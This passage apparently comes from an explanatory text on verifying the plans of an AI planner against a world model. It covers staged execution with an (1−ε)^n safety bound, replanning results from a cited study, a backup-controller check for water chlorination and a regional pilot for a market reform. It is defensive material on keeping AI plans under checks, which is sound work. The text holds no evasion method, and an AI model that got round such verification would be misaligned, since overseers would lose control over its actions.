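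*Execution in stages* makes it possible to correct the plan with measurements taken along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend approving a plan only for a limited time and then checking again. By their formula, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n* over *n* steps. With an error probability of 0.1% an hour, that is at least 97.6% for a day and 84.5% for a week. The estimate of ε has to come from plans that the planner selected, because the model's errors on ordinary plans are likely to be smaller.

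Carrying out a plan in stages does not fix a model that scores plans wrongly. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner succeeded in 23% of attempts without observing real outcomes, and in 30% when it observed the outcome of every step and replanned. The observations corrected its starting point, but it still scored each new plan by comparing a short prediction with a distant goal.

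The measurements must also arrive in time. Water may take a day to reach the farthest tap, so a sensor there would detect a low chlorine dose only after a day's supply had entered the pipes. Ammann describes a verifier that would help by checking that a simple backup controller can still return the system to safety after each of the next few steps. The water company would then approve a step only if the operators' usual schedule could still restore the chlorine level in time.

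For the market reform, the government could start with one region. This would supply the referent that the model lacks, and if the predictions for that region proved accurate, the validation grade could rise to 2. The test would be imperfect because companies may behave differently while a reform is local and temporary. Some steps are also hard to reverse. If the new prices cause a power station to close in the first year, the government cannot reopen it quickly when monitoring shows that the prediction was wrong, so that step needs strong evidence before the pilot begins.
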